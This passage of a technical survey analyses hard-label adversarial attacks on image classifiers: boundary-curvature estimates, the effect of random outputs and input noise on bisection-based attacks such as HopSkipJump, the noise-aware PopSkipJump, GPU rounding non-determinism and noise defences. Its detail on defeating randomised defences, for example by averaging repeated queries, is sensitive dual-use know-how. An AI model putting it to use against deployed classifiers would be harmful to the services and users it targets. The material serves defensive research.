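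A flatter boundary can be harder to approximate with a plane if it is also farther away, because the plane's error as a fraction of the distance grows in proportion to curvature times distance, κD. If D grows sevenfold while κ falls by half, that fraction rises 3.5 times. Paiton and colleagues don't report κD.

### Estimates from labels alone

Sun estimated boundary curvature with hard labels during attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. The method builds on CGBA, whose semicircular search finds a second boundary point. Sun then assumes that the boundary between the two points is a circular arc. Many arcs pass through both points, and each has its own closest point to the original image. These closest points form a curve, and bisection along it finds a third boundary point, which determines the circle.

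Sun sets the distance from the original image to the current boundary point to 1, so the estimate is κD, the curvature multiplied by that distance. The tables give the logarithm of κD without stating the base. The logarithm must be natural, because Sun discards estimates above 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, but reports averages of 3.24 to 3.44 for targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50. These averages correspond to κD of about 25 to 31, or a radius of curvature about 1/31 to 1/25 of the current distance.

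Converted in this way, Sun's averages for targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks are:

| Network | κD at distance 30–40 | κD at distance 70–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.5 | 31.2 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 1.2 to 2.2 | 8.2 to 10.6 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Smoothed, σ = 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The smoothed networks come from work on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the majority label. For the standard network, κD rises with distance, but the curvature κ falls. Dividing κD by the midpoint of each distance range gives a curvature of about 0.73 at a distance of 35 and 0.42 at 75.

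Training for other kinds of robustness had much less effect. Three ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand ordinary corruptions, such as blur or noise, still had κD between about 15 and 27.

Sun concludes that networks with more sharply curved boundaries are more vulnerable. Standard and adversarially trained networks differ greatly in curvature, but the ranking among the adversarially trained ones is less consistent with this conclusion. Of three CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 changes, the most robust kept 83.7% accuracy under attack and the second 78.8%, yet the most robust had higher estimated curvature than the second in all five distance ranges.

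In targeted attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network, κD averaged 0.19 at distances below 1. Seven adversarially trained networks had averages between 0.04 and 0.19 at distances of 1 to 2. These estimates suggest that adversarial training reduces κ enough to keep the boundaries at least as flat relative to their distance, even though they are farther away.

The largest differences are between targeted and untargeted attacks. Sun compared the two on standard classifiers with 50 pairs of images:

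| Dataset and distance | κD, targeted | κD, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0–1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 1–2 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 2–3 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 3–4 | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, 0–10 | 9.3 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, 10–20 | 11.4 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet, 20–30 | 18.7 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, 30–40 | 25.5 | 0.41 |

For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, approximating the boundary with a plane gives an error of κD/2, which is between 20% and 56% of the current distance, so a plane is a rough but usable guide. For targeted attacks, the curvature estimates are so high that this formula no longer applies, and a plane is useful only for much shorter steps.

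The absolute values are reported to two decimal places but are less certain than that. A circle through two boundary points can't have a diameter smaller than the gap between them, so an estimate of 25 is possible only if the gap is at most 8% of the current distance.

At a corner, the estimate depends mainly on the distance between the two points. Suppose the boundary turns by 40° halfway between them. A circle through both points and the corner has a curvature of 13 if the points are 0.1 apart, and 26 if they are 0.05 apart. A slow attack, which takes shorter steps, can therefore produce a higher estimate than a fast one on the same boundary. Since targeted attacks converge more slowly, step length may account for part of the difference in the table.

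Estimating curvature within the search plane also exaggerates it. If the plane contains only a fraction q of the true normal vector, the estimate is larger by a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.1, a boundary with κD = 2.5 would give an estimate of 25. This sharper curve does affect the attack, which moves within the plane, but the estimate isn't comparable with the principal curvatures that Paiton and colleagues measured.

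One of Sun's experiments fits this explanation. Using 40 initial queries instead of 10 to estimate the normal vector reduced the average logarithm of κD from 1.79 to 1.49, which corresponds to a 26% lower κD. Sun attributes the reduction to a direction leading to a flatter region, but a plane closer to the true normal would have the same effect. The estimated normals were still off by 38° to 48°, even within the plane.

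That experiment used a standard CIFAR-10 classifier at distances of 1 to 2, for which the main results give a logarithm of −0.63. The values of κD from the experiment and the main results differ by a factor of at least eight, and the paper doesn't explain why. The estimates are therefore better evidence of large differences between networks tested in the same way than of any particular radius.

### Vision Transformers

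Neither Paiton and colleagues nor Sun tested a Vision Transformer, so the evidence about the shape of its boundary is indirect. Measuring the curvature directly looks feasible, because Vision Transformers are smooth enough for the curvature formula and one can estimate the mean curvature by averaging over random directions along the boundary, without computing the full Hessian.

*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) examines how a network's internal features, the outputs of the last layer before the class scores, change as an image moves along a straight line. It compares two CNNs, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Each of the 50 steps changes every pixel value by 0.001, in the direction that initially increases the classification loss. The full path has a Euclidean length of 19.4 for a 224 by 224 colour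 image.

The CNNs' features moved in nearly straight lines. For some images, the transformers' features turned sharply in the first few steps and then straightened out. Images whose features turned sharply were also harder to attack with an iterative method that uses the network's gradients.

A network can have curved feature paths and a straight decision boundary. Suppose it has two features, x and 100y², and the label depends only on x. When an image moves diagonally, its features follow a parabola, but the boundary is a straight line. The feature paths also run from the image towards the boundary, whereas boundary curvature measures how the boundary bends along its own surface. A hard-label attack that begins far from the image may make most of its queries outside the region where the feature paths bend.

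Kim, Park and colleagues also found that the distance to a wrong label along these straight lines was generally longer for the transformers. They argue that a much closer boundary exists but is hard to find because the features curve. As evidence, they moved each image in a random direction, then found a wrong label after a shorter second move. However, they measured the second move from the displaced image. For Swin-T, the random move alone had a length of 19.4, so the result doesn't establish that a boundary lies close to the original image.

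Attack results are no more conclusive. Zhou and colleagues report that attacks designed for CNNs work poorly on Vision Transformers, but they attribute this to the division of images into patches, not to curvature. Their own attack changes only nine low-frequency coefficients per colour channel in each 16 by 16 patch, which reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to 5,292. This reduction would make random probes more informative even if the boundary were flat.

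Differences in final distance don't isolate curvature either. ARS-OPT found smaller changes for a Swin Transformer than for Inception-v4, for example, but the Swin Transformer's boundary may lie closer to the inputs. None of these results shows that a Vision Transformer's boundary is flatter or more curved than a CNN's.

### From a working attack to a flat boundary

A successful attack is weak evidence of a flat boundary, because many attacks work on curved ones. Liu and colleagues review RayS and its successor ADBA, neither of which estimates a normal vector or approximates the boundary with a plane. ADBA often compares two directions by shortening the perturbation along both and checking which still gives a wrong label, so it doesn't have to measure the distance to the boundary in each direction separately.

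The Boundary Attack requires the boundary to be flat only at the scale of its steps, and the attack can shorten them. Suppose the misclassified images form a ball of radius 0.5 whose nearest point is 2 units from the original image, so that κD is 4. GeoDA's iterations would move away from that point, but the Boundary Attack could still reach it by taking many short steps.

CGBA is built on the assumption that the boundary is flat, but it can tolerate curvature. Each new boundary point it finds is closer to the original image, whatever the boundary's shape. A falling distance therefore shows that the search keeps finding misclassified images, but not that the boundary is straight between successive points.

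Comparing two attacks on the same network is more informative. On a flat boundary, CGBA-H can't find a closer point than CGBA in the same plane, even if the estimate of the normal vector is poor. But in Sun's targeted attacks on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the mean distance after 1,000 queries was 89.1 with CGBA and 63.9 with CGBA-H. The comparison isn't exact, because the two attacks search different planes over a whole run, but a gap this large is strong evidence that the boundary isn't flat at that scale.

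Estimating the curvature helped much less than dropping the assumption of flatness. Sun's attack, which fits a circle to the boundary, reached 64.2 when it moved to the predicted closest point and 62.8 when it adjusted the move to avoid getting stuck later. The better result is less than 2% below CGBA-H's.

An attack can fail because the boundary is too far away, so failure doesn't imply that the boundary is curved. Even with full access to their adversarially trained network, Paiton and colleagues found no wrong label within a distance of 1 for 40% of the images it classified correctly. A hard-label attack limited to changes of that size would probably fail on those images even if the boundary were flat.

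## What breaks when the same input can get different labels

Even a smooth, nearly flat boundary helps an attack only if each returned label reliably shows which side of the boundary the queried point is on. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that query-based attacks implicitly assume this, because they treat each output as the model's response to exactly the image submitted.

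### The exact assumption

These attacks need a deterministic classifier, one that returns the same label C(x) every time it is queried at x. The label must not depend on chance or on earlier queries.

Even without randomness, a classifier can break the assumption that its answers don't depend on earlier queries. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier that adds noise to each image and then removes it, cycling through a fixed list of noise patterns. With two patterns, an image can get one label on odd-numbered queries and another on even-numbered ones. With only one pattern, the classifier still adds noise but is deterministic. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) mentions detectors that compare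 each query with earlier ones. A service that changed its answers after such a detection would also break the assumption.

The determinism assumption concerns only the label. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive random number as a defence against attacks that use scores. This changes the scores but not their order, so the label stays the same. *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) considers a classifier that returns its predicted label and that label's confidence unchanged but randomises the confidences of the other classes. A hard-label attacker, who sees only the label, gets deterministic outputs from both classifiers if the underlying network is deterministic.

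### The majority-vote boundary

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomised classifier as a function that gives each input a probability distribution over labels. A query draws one label from that distribution. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which, for every input, one label has probability 1. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) uses the same model and assumes that repeated queries at one point are independent draws.

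When outputs are random, the boundary can become a zone in which the probability of a wrong label rises gradually. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define a majority-vote classifier by imagining infinitely many queries at each point and returning the most frequent label. This classifier is deterministic, so its boundary, where the two most likely labels are equally likely, can have a normal vector and curvature in the usual sense.

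The most frequent label can have a probability below one half. If an image gets "tiger cat" with probability 0.40, "bus" with 0.35 and "lorry" with 0.25, "tiger cat" wins the vote, but 60% of single queries return a wrong label. An untargeted attack that records only whether each label is right or wrong therefore searches for the surface where the original label has probability one half. That surface is the same as the majority-vote boundary when only two labels are likely, but otherwise it can lie closer to the original image.

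Researchers also define success against a random classifier in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack as successful if it fools the model most of the time, but their formal definition compares expected scores. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, also use expected scores, and note that one version of randomised smoothing uses the most frequent label instead. The two rules can give different labels. For example, if a network gives tiger cat 0.51 and bus 0.49 on 60% of queries, and tiger cat 0.05 and bus 0.95 on the rest, the most frequent label is tiger cat, but bus has the higher expected score, 0.67 against 0.33. A hard-label attacker can estimate how often each label appears, but not the expected scores.

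Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who needs only one error and can submit the same image repeatedly. If each answer is right with probability p, all N answers are right with probability p^N. For p = 0.95 and N = 20 this is 0.36, so the attacker succeeds 64% of the time. By this criterion, randomness helps the attacker. Lucas and colleagues state that p^N never exceeds the accuracy of the same classifier with its randomness fixed. For a single image, that accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the statement holds only on average over the possible fixed draws.

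The rest of this section uses the majority-vote criterion, which fits an attacker who wants an image that the classifier usually gets wrong.

### Bisection

Suppose the flip rate ν is 5% at every point. The probability that 15 bisection steps are all correct is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. HopSkipJump needs 26 steps on a 224 by 224 colour image, which lowers the probability to about 0.26.

The damage depends on when the error happens. Suppose the search interval is 50 units long and the boundary is 15 units from the original image. The first query, at 25 units, should return a label other than the original. If it returns the original label by mistake, bisection keeps the half from 25 to 50, which doesn't contain the boundary. Every point in that half is truly misclassified, so each later correct answer moves the far end inwards, and the search ends at 25.

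An error at step k can leave the result up to 50/2ᵏ units from the boundary, which is 25 units for the first step, 1.6 for the fifth and 0.05 for the tenth. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the result after 15 steps is on average about 1.3 units from it. Without noise, the final interval is 0.0015 units long.

The opposite mistake can be worse. If the boundary is at 40 units and the query at 25 returns a wrong label by chance, the search ends 15 units inside the correctly labelled region. Nearly all probes from there have the same true label, so their average gives almost no information about the normal vector.

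A similar problem can occur in HopSkipJump after each step along the normal. The attack checks that the new point is misclassified and halves the step if it isn't. If the model returns a wrong label at this check for a point it usually classifies correctly, the attack starts a bisection between two points that are both usually classified correctly.

Ray-search attacks also rely on individual answers from the model. OPT magnifies any bisection error when it estimates a slope. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, RayS checks each new direction with one query at the current best distance. If that query falsely returns the original label, RayS discards a better direction, and if it falsely returns a wrong label, RayS starts a useless bisection. When *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions and only one truly fools the model, both answers must flip to reverse the ranking. At a flip rate of 5%, this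 happens 0.25% of the time, while a single flip produces a false tie 9.5% of the time.

### Estimating the normal vector

Random flips do much less damage to the normal estimate, because one wrong answer among 200 probes changes the average by only 0.01. Each recorded label has the right sign with probability 1 − ν and the opposite sign with probability ν, so its expected value shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ν. The random sideways remainder stays about the same size. For N probes in d dimensions, with N much smaller than d, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal becomes

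$$(1-2\nu)\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi d}}.$$

Restoring the original accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many probes:

| Flip rate ν | Remaining signal | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |

At ν = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and no number of probes is enough.

This calculation assumes that the probes start from the boundary, but they may not if bisection fails. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also analyze a starting point some distance from the boundary. If that distance equals the typical height of a probe above or below the boundary, the attack needs 2.7 times as many probes. At three times that height, it needs about 8,100 times as many, unless it corrects for unbalanced labels as HopSkipJump does. Output noise can therefore do most of its harm to the normal estimate by making bisection miss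 the boundary.

### Accepting the final image

An attack that checks its result with one query can accept an image that the classifier usually gets right. Suppose one candidate in ten is truly misclassified and the flip rate is 5%. Then 9.5% of all candidates are truly misclassified and pass the check, and another 4.5% pass by mistake, so about a third of the accepted images are false successes.

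Attacks also keep the smallest change that passes, which makes false successes more likely. A point between the original image and the boundary has a smaller change than any true adversarial example in that direction, so the attack keeps it whenever a flipped label makes it pass. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues applies this test at every step and never rechecks a point it has accepted.

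If the classifier draws new random settings for each prediction, even a correct check may not apply to the next query. Däubener and Fischer derive the exact condition for linear scores. Suppose an attack moves an image 3 units, straight to a flat boundary. If the next draw produces a boundary at the same shortest distance but tilted by 10°, the image would have to move 3/cos 10°, or 3.05 units, in the old direction to reach it, so the attack falls short by 0.05 units. Moving slightly past the boundary would correct this error, but the attacker doesn't know in advance how much the draws vary.

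### Noise on the input

Noise added to the input can change the label only near the boundary, whereas random flips of the output affect every query equally. Let the classifier return C(x + η), where each entry of η is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and x lies a distance h from it on the wrongly labelled side, a query returns a wrong label with probability Φ(h/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

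Byun and colleagues tested σ = 0.01, among other values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this noise has a length of about 3.9, but only the component perpendicular to a flat boundary can carry the image across it. That component is typically about 0.01, so the flip rate is 50% for an image on the boundary, 16% at a distance of 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.03.

Early bisection steps are therefore nearly always correct, and a search along the normal ends within a few hundredths of a unit of the boundary. If a line crosses the boundary at a slant, more of it lies in the noisy zone. When the cosine of its angle with the normal is 0.02, moving 0.5 units along the line changes the distance from the boundary by only 0.01.

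An error of 0.01 is small compared with most adversarial changes, but it is far too large for HopSkipJump's probes, which typically end only 0.00000009 from the boundary when the original image is 5 units away. The noise then decides nearly every label. For a flat boundary and probes centred on it, the number needed to match the noiseless estimate grows by a factor of

$$1+\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt d}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

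where σ√d is the typical length of the noise and δ is the probe radius. For σ = 0.01 and a 224 by 224 colour image, this gives:

| Probe radius δ | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 3.9 | 2 times |
| 1 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 1,500 times |
| 0.000033 (HopSkipJump at distance 5) | 14 billion times |

Pinot and colleagues prove a related limit that doesn't require a flat boundary. Moving an image by a distance α changes the probability of any label by at most 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1. A probe one tenth as long as σ therefore changes it by at most 4%, whatever the classifier. The bound also limits the slope of each label's probability to about 0.4/σ. Input noise thus breaks determinism but makes the label probabilities Lipschitz, even if the network's own scores are discontinuous.

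The noise can also move the majority-vote boundary. Suppose the original label covers a ball of radius 10. In high dimensions, noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so it pushes points away from the centre. With σ = 0.01 and 150,528 dimensions, it adds about 15 to their squared distance from the centre. The majority-vote boundary is therefore a sphere of radius √(100 − 15), or about 9.2. This shift of 0.8 is far larger than the width of the zone in which labels are uncertain.

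Byun and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that averaging many noisy outputs doesn't recover the output of the noiseless network. That is true, but it matters only to an attacker whose target is the noiseless network. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier that answers the queries needs the shifted boundary, which repeated queries reveal.

### The cost of repeating queries

The obvious repair is to query each point r times and take the most frequent label. If the flips are independent and only two labels are likely, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the vote is wrong:

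$$P(\text{wrong vote}) \le e^{-2r(1/2-\nu)^2}$$

Keeping this bound below 1% takes 37 repeats at ν = 0.25 and about 920 at ν = 0.45. The bound overestimates the number needed, since exact binomial probabilities give 19 and about 540. With either method, the number of repeats grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1/2 − ν)² as the flip rate approaches one half.

A 1% error per vote still leaves a 14% chance of at least one wrong vote in 15 bisection steps. To cut that chance to 1% at ν = 0.25, Hoeffding's bound requires 59 repeats per step, or 885 queries instead of 15.

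With input noise, the number of queries needed for a reliable vote rises sharply near the boundary. By the same bound, it is about 1,450 at a height of one tenth of σ and about 145,000 at one hundredth of σ. A fixed number of repeats therefore uses more queries than necessary far from the boundary and too few close to it.

Repeating queries is also the wrong way to fix the normal estimate. At ν = 0.25, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to 16%, but the same budget then covers only a third as many directions. Querying 300 different directions once each gives a cosine 26% higher than querying 100 directions three times each. Repeated queries reduce only the effect of the flips, while new directions also reduce the sampling error.

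None of this works unless the repeated answers are independent. If the classifier derives its noise from the image, every repeat returns the same label, so the classifier is deterministic. An attacker can test for randomness by repeating a query until two different outputs appear. With two possible labels, this takes 3 queries on average at a flip rate of 50% and about 20 at 5%. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) identifies vulnerability to this test as a weakness in a randomised version of its own defence against score-based attacks.

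### PopSkipJump

PopSkipJump, an attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJump's overall loop but replaces bisection and adjusts the number of probes to the noise. The researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier hard-label attack designed for random outputs.

The new search never discards part of the interval. It starts with a probability for every possible boundary position and updates these after each query. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in a 50-unit interval and the flip rate is known to be 5%. If a query at 25 returns the original label, ordinary bisection discards the half below 25, while the new search raises the probability that the boundary lies beyond 25 to 95%. If a query just past 25 then returns the wrong label, the two halves become about equally likely again, and a second wrong label there makes the half below 25 about 19 times as likely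 as the other.

In practice the flip rate is unknown and the boundary may be a gradual zone. PopSkipJump therefore assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line:

$$p(x)=\varepsilon+\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1+e^{-4s(x-z)}}$$

Here x increases towards the original image, z is the centre of the zone, s is its steepness and ε is the flip rate far from the centre. The search estimates z, s and ε together and makes each query at the point expected to give the most information about them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the true probabilities along such lines and report that the curve fitted almost every image they checked.

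The attack then calculates how many probes it needs to estimate the normal as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. If C is the expected cosine to match, the number is

$$n\approx\frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\alpha^2},$$

where α is the average signal per probe along the normal. For flips at a sharp boundary, α = (1 − 2ε)√(2/π), which gives the 1/(1 − 2ν)² rule again. The same formula decides when to stop locating the boundary. Typically, after every ten search queries, PopSkipJump recalculates n and stops once it has changed by ten or less, because further search would cost more queries than it saves.

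PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes. On CIFAR-10, its probe radius is 0.185 times the current distance, about 570 times the radius Chen and colleagues chose for HopSkipJump. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, it is 0.28 times the distance. Longer probes overcome more input noise but need a flatter boundary. By the earlier estimate, the CIFAR-10 radius gives reasonably balanced labels only if the mean curvature times the distance is below about 0.2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that increasing the radius by several orders of magnitude hardly changed HopSkipJump's results on deterministic networks, which suggests that the mean curvature was low enough on the networks they tested.

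To measure the effect of output noise, they replaced the label of a small MNIST classifier with a random other label on 0%, 5% or 10% of queries. For 500 images, the median results were:

| Attack | Distance at 0% | Distance at 5% | Distance at 10% | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, each query three times | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
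| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, each query three times | 0.49 | 15.60 | 15.90 | 82,716 |

The distances are rescaled, and another table in the paper gives the same results divided by 100, so the ratios are more informative than the values. At 5% noise, the median distance is 3.5 times its noise-free value for HopSkipJump and 34 times for the Boundary Attack.

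Three repeats help HopSkipJump considerably but do nothing for the Boundary Attack, probably in part because the Boundary Attack never rechecks an accepted point. At a 5% flip rate, a vote of three is still wrong about 0.7% of the time, or up to 200 times in some 27,600 votes. False successes are also much more common than false failures, because a flip picks one of the nine other labels at random. A correctly classified image gets a wrong label on 5% of queries, but a misclassified image gets its original label back on only about 0.6%.

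Without noise, PopSkipJump used 14,270 queries, 11% more than HopSkipJump. This rose by 25% at 5% noise and by almost the same amount at 10%, although the formula for symmetric flips predicts increases of 23% and 56%. The published settings let the search choose between only two noise levels, which may explain why the total barely changed between 5% and 10% noise.

Before measuring these distances, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues move each result to the majority-vote boundary along the line between it and the original image, using the true label probabilities, which an attacker can't see. The distances therefore show whether the attack found a good direction, not how often the final images fool the classifier. A real attacker would still have to go somewhat past the boundary in that direction to get mostly wrong labels. With input noise of σ = 0.01 and a flat boundary, an extra 0.023 along the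 normal is enough for 99% wrong labels. With random flips, no distance raises the share of wrong labels much above 1 − ν.

The other tests used four kinds of randomness:

- drawing the label at random according to the network's probabilities
- dropout, which switches off random units in the network
- normal noise on the input
- random cropping and resizing

On 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump's median distance after 32 iterations stayed almost constant as the noise increased, while HopSkipJump's grew quickly. To achieve this, PopSkipJump needed up to a million queries per image at high noise levels.

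For labels drawn from the network's probabilities, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Much of this gap came from HopSkipJump's tiny probe radius. It improved dramatically when given PopSkipJump's radius, though PopSkipJump still performed much better. The exact choice of n also seems to matter less than the theory suggests. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's number of probes per iteration by up to five on a deterministic network, the distance it reached with a given total number of queries hardly changed. They concede that their formulas for n are not essential to the attack's efficiency.

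### Later measurements

*Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train an attacker, and includes a case where the attacker sees only labels. But most of the later measurements of repeated queries come from attacks that use scores. They still help show which parts of an attack benefit from repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the Square attack, which changes random square patches and keeps a change only if the score improves, against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with noise added to the input. With 1,000 queries in total, the network's accuracy under attack was 52.9% when the attack queried each point once, 42.0% when it averaged five queries per point, and 35.0% when it averaged ten. Repeating queries thus made the attack stronger, even though it could take far fewer steps.

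Repeating queries didn't help NES, which averages score differences over many random directions. With the same total of 1,000 queries, accuracy under attack was 92.4% with one query per point and 94.0% with five. This is consistent with the analysis for labels, where an attack needs a reliable answer to decide whether to keep or discard a point but usually gains more from new directions when it averages over many.

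## Sources of non-determinism and how much they protect

A classifier with no random component can still return different labels for the same image, because computers round the result of every addition and the order of the additions can vary. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Some operators also add randomness as a defence.

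### Rounding and the order of addition

A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many threads. If the program adds each partial result as soon as it is ready, the order of addition depends on timing. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, measured how close to the boundary a point must be for the order to change its label. They used a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and double-precision numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Over 1,000 identical runs per point, labels changed only within about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the boundary. When the researchers imposed different orders of addition, labels changed up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary.

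HopSkipJump's probes typically end about 9 × 10⁻⁸ from the boundary when the original image is 5 units away, so fewer than 1% of them would end within 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it. The measured distances are also surprisingly large, since double-precision rounding errors in a sum of 1,000 terms should stay below 10⁻¹² for coordinates of about 1. The inputs may have been larger, or the precision lower, than the description suggests.

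Other jobs on the same GPU can bias the order of addition. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of a suitable size alongside the classifier, which pushed points near the boundary into a chosen class at least 82.7% of the time. Repeating the query wouldn't average out such a bias. For graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, they report that ignoring these machine effects can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%.

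Non-determinism can change an image network's label only within a certain distance of the decision boundary, equal to the change in the score margin divided by the margin's slope. Suppose rounding in single precision (about seven digits) changes the margin by 0.00001. The ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted has a slope of about 146 per unit, so the label could change only within about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the boundary. That distance is large enough to disturb HopSkipJump's probes, but with a probe radius of 0.1, a typical probe would be about 0.00026 from the boundary, thousands of times farther away.

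Coarser number formats matter more. In bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a network with the same slope outputs scores of about 10 in this format, movements shorter than about 0.0004 are too small to show up in its margin. This distance is 5,000 times the typical height of a HopSkipJump probe above the boundary, so rounding inside the network would mostly determine the labels of such probes, even if every answer is repeatable.

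### Batches, hardware and model updates

Servers usually process several queries together in a batch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes how continuous batching changes which queries share a batch from moment to moment. The software may then use a different routine for the same calculation, and so add the numbers in a different order.

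*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) measured the effect on labels by training 180 text classifiers and changing one serving condition at a time. In single precision, varying only the batch shape changed no labels. In bf16, it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of predicted probability from one class to another, and the labels that changed were mostly for texts whose classes were nearly tied. Switching from single precision to bf16 changed about 1% of the labels from a GPT-2 classifier that compares how likely the text is under each class, but none from a BERT classifier.

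Converting a network's internal values to 8-bit integers is a common way to save computation, and it requires choosing a scale. When Kasa and colleagues replaced a fixed scale with one computed from each batch, 4 of 192 labels from the GPT-2 classifier changed. With a per-batch scale, the label for one user's input can depend on what other users submit at the same moment.

Repeating a query with the same batch, hardware and software gave exactly the same scores on every system tested, so these changes are not independent random flips. If an attacker took a majority vote under constant conditions, the repeated queries would all return the same answer, right or wrong, and varying traffic could change that answer later.

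Software can remove much of this variation. *DiFR* (2025) describes GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch and are identical as long as the model, implementation and device stay the same. But services often mix GPU types and software versions, so the label can still depend on which machine handles the query.

A silent model update replaces one deterministic classifier with another. If it shifts the boundary by 0.01, a boundary point that HopSkipJump found earlier is now over 100,000 times as far from the boundary as a probe normally is, and the classifier gives every probe the same label. An attacker who resends a few earlier queries may notice the change and can then find the boundary again with only another 26 bisection queries. The Boundary Attack never rechecks an accepted point, so it could continue from an image that the new model classifies correctly.

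### Noise on inputs and internal features

Input noise strong enough to stop a noise-aware attack also causes errors on ordinary images. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against PopSkipJump, the attack built for random outputs. The attack had 20,000 queries to find an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 3:

| Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
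|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |

Without noise, the network's accuracy was 95% on clean images and must have been about 47% under attack, because the researchers report a gain of almost 13 points at σ = 0.07. They attacked only 100 images per setting, so each accuracy under attack has a standard error of about 5 points.

The randomised feature defence of Nguyen and colleagues adds fresh normal noise to the output of a hidden layer at every query. Let h be that output and s the standard deviation of the noise. To a first approximation, the noise changes the score margin by a random amount with standard deviation s‖∇ₕS‖. Dividing by the margin's slope with respect to the image turns this into a distance:

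$$w = s\,\frac{\|\nabla_h S\|}{\|\nabla_x S\|}$$

Near a flat boundary, the defence therefore affects labels the same way as input noise with σ = w. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratio of the two gradients grows as an image moves towards an adversarial example, which makes the answers less reliable as the attack proceeds.

Their analysis assumes that the noise leaves the average scores unchanged. Under that assumption, as they point out, every adversarial example for the original network is still one for the defended network, so the defence can only make these examples harder to find.

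They also tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against SignFlip, a label-only attack that alternately shrinks the change to the image and reverses the sign of some randomly chosen parts of it. VGG19 is a 19-layer CNN:

| Network | Noise added to | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | nothing | 97.7% | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | input | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | features | 92.1% | 82.5% |
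| VGG19 | nothing | 96.3% | 6.4% |
| VGG19 | input | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| VGG19 | features | 93.5% | 76.5% |

Both kinds of noise made the networks much more robust but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points, and input noise worked better than feature noise on both networks. AAA, a defence that alters the scores but not the label, gave no protection against SignFlip.

SignFlip can't allow for noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated queries with attacks that use scores, but not with label-only attacks. On VGG19 with feature noise, accuracy under the Square attack was 58.4% after 10,000 queries when the attack queried each point once, and 23.1% when it averaged ten answers per point. With input noise, averaging reduced accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2%. Averaging removes zero-mean noise, and the remaining protection is mostly that the attacker needs more queries.

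### Noise only near the boundary

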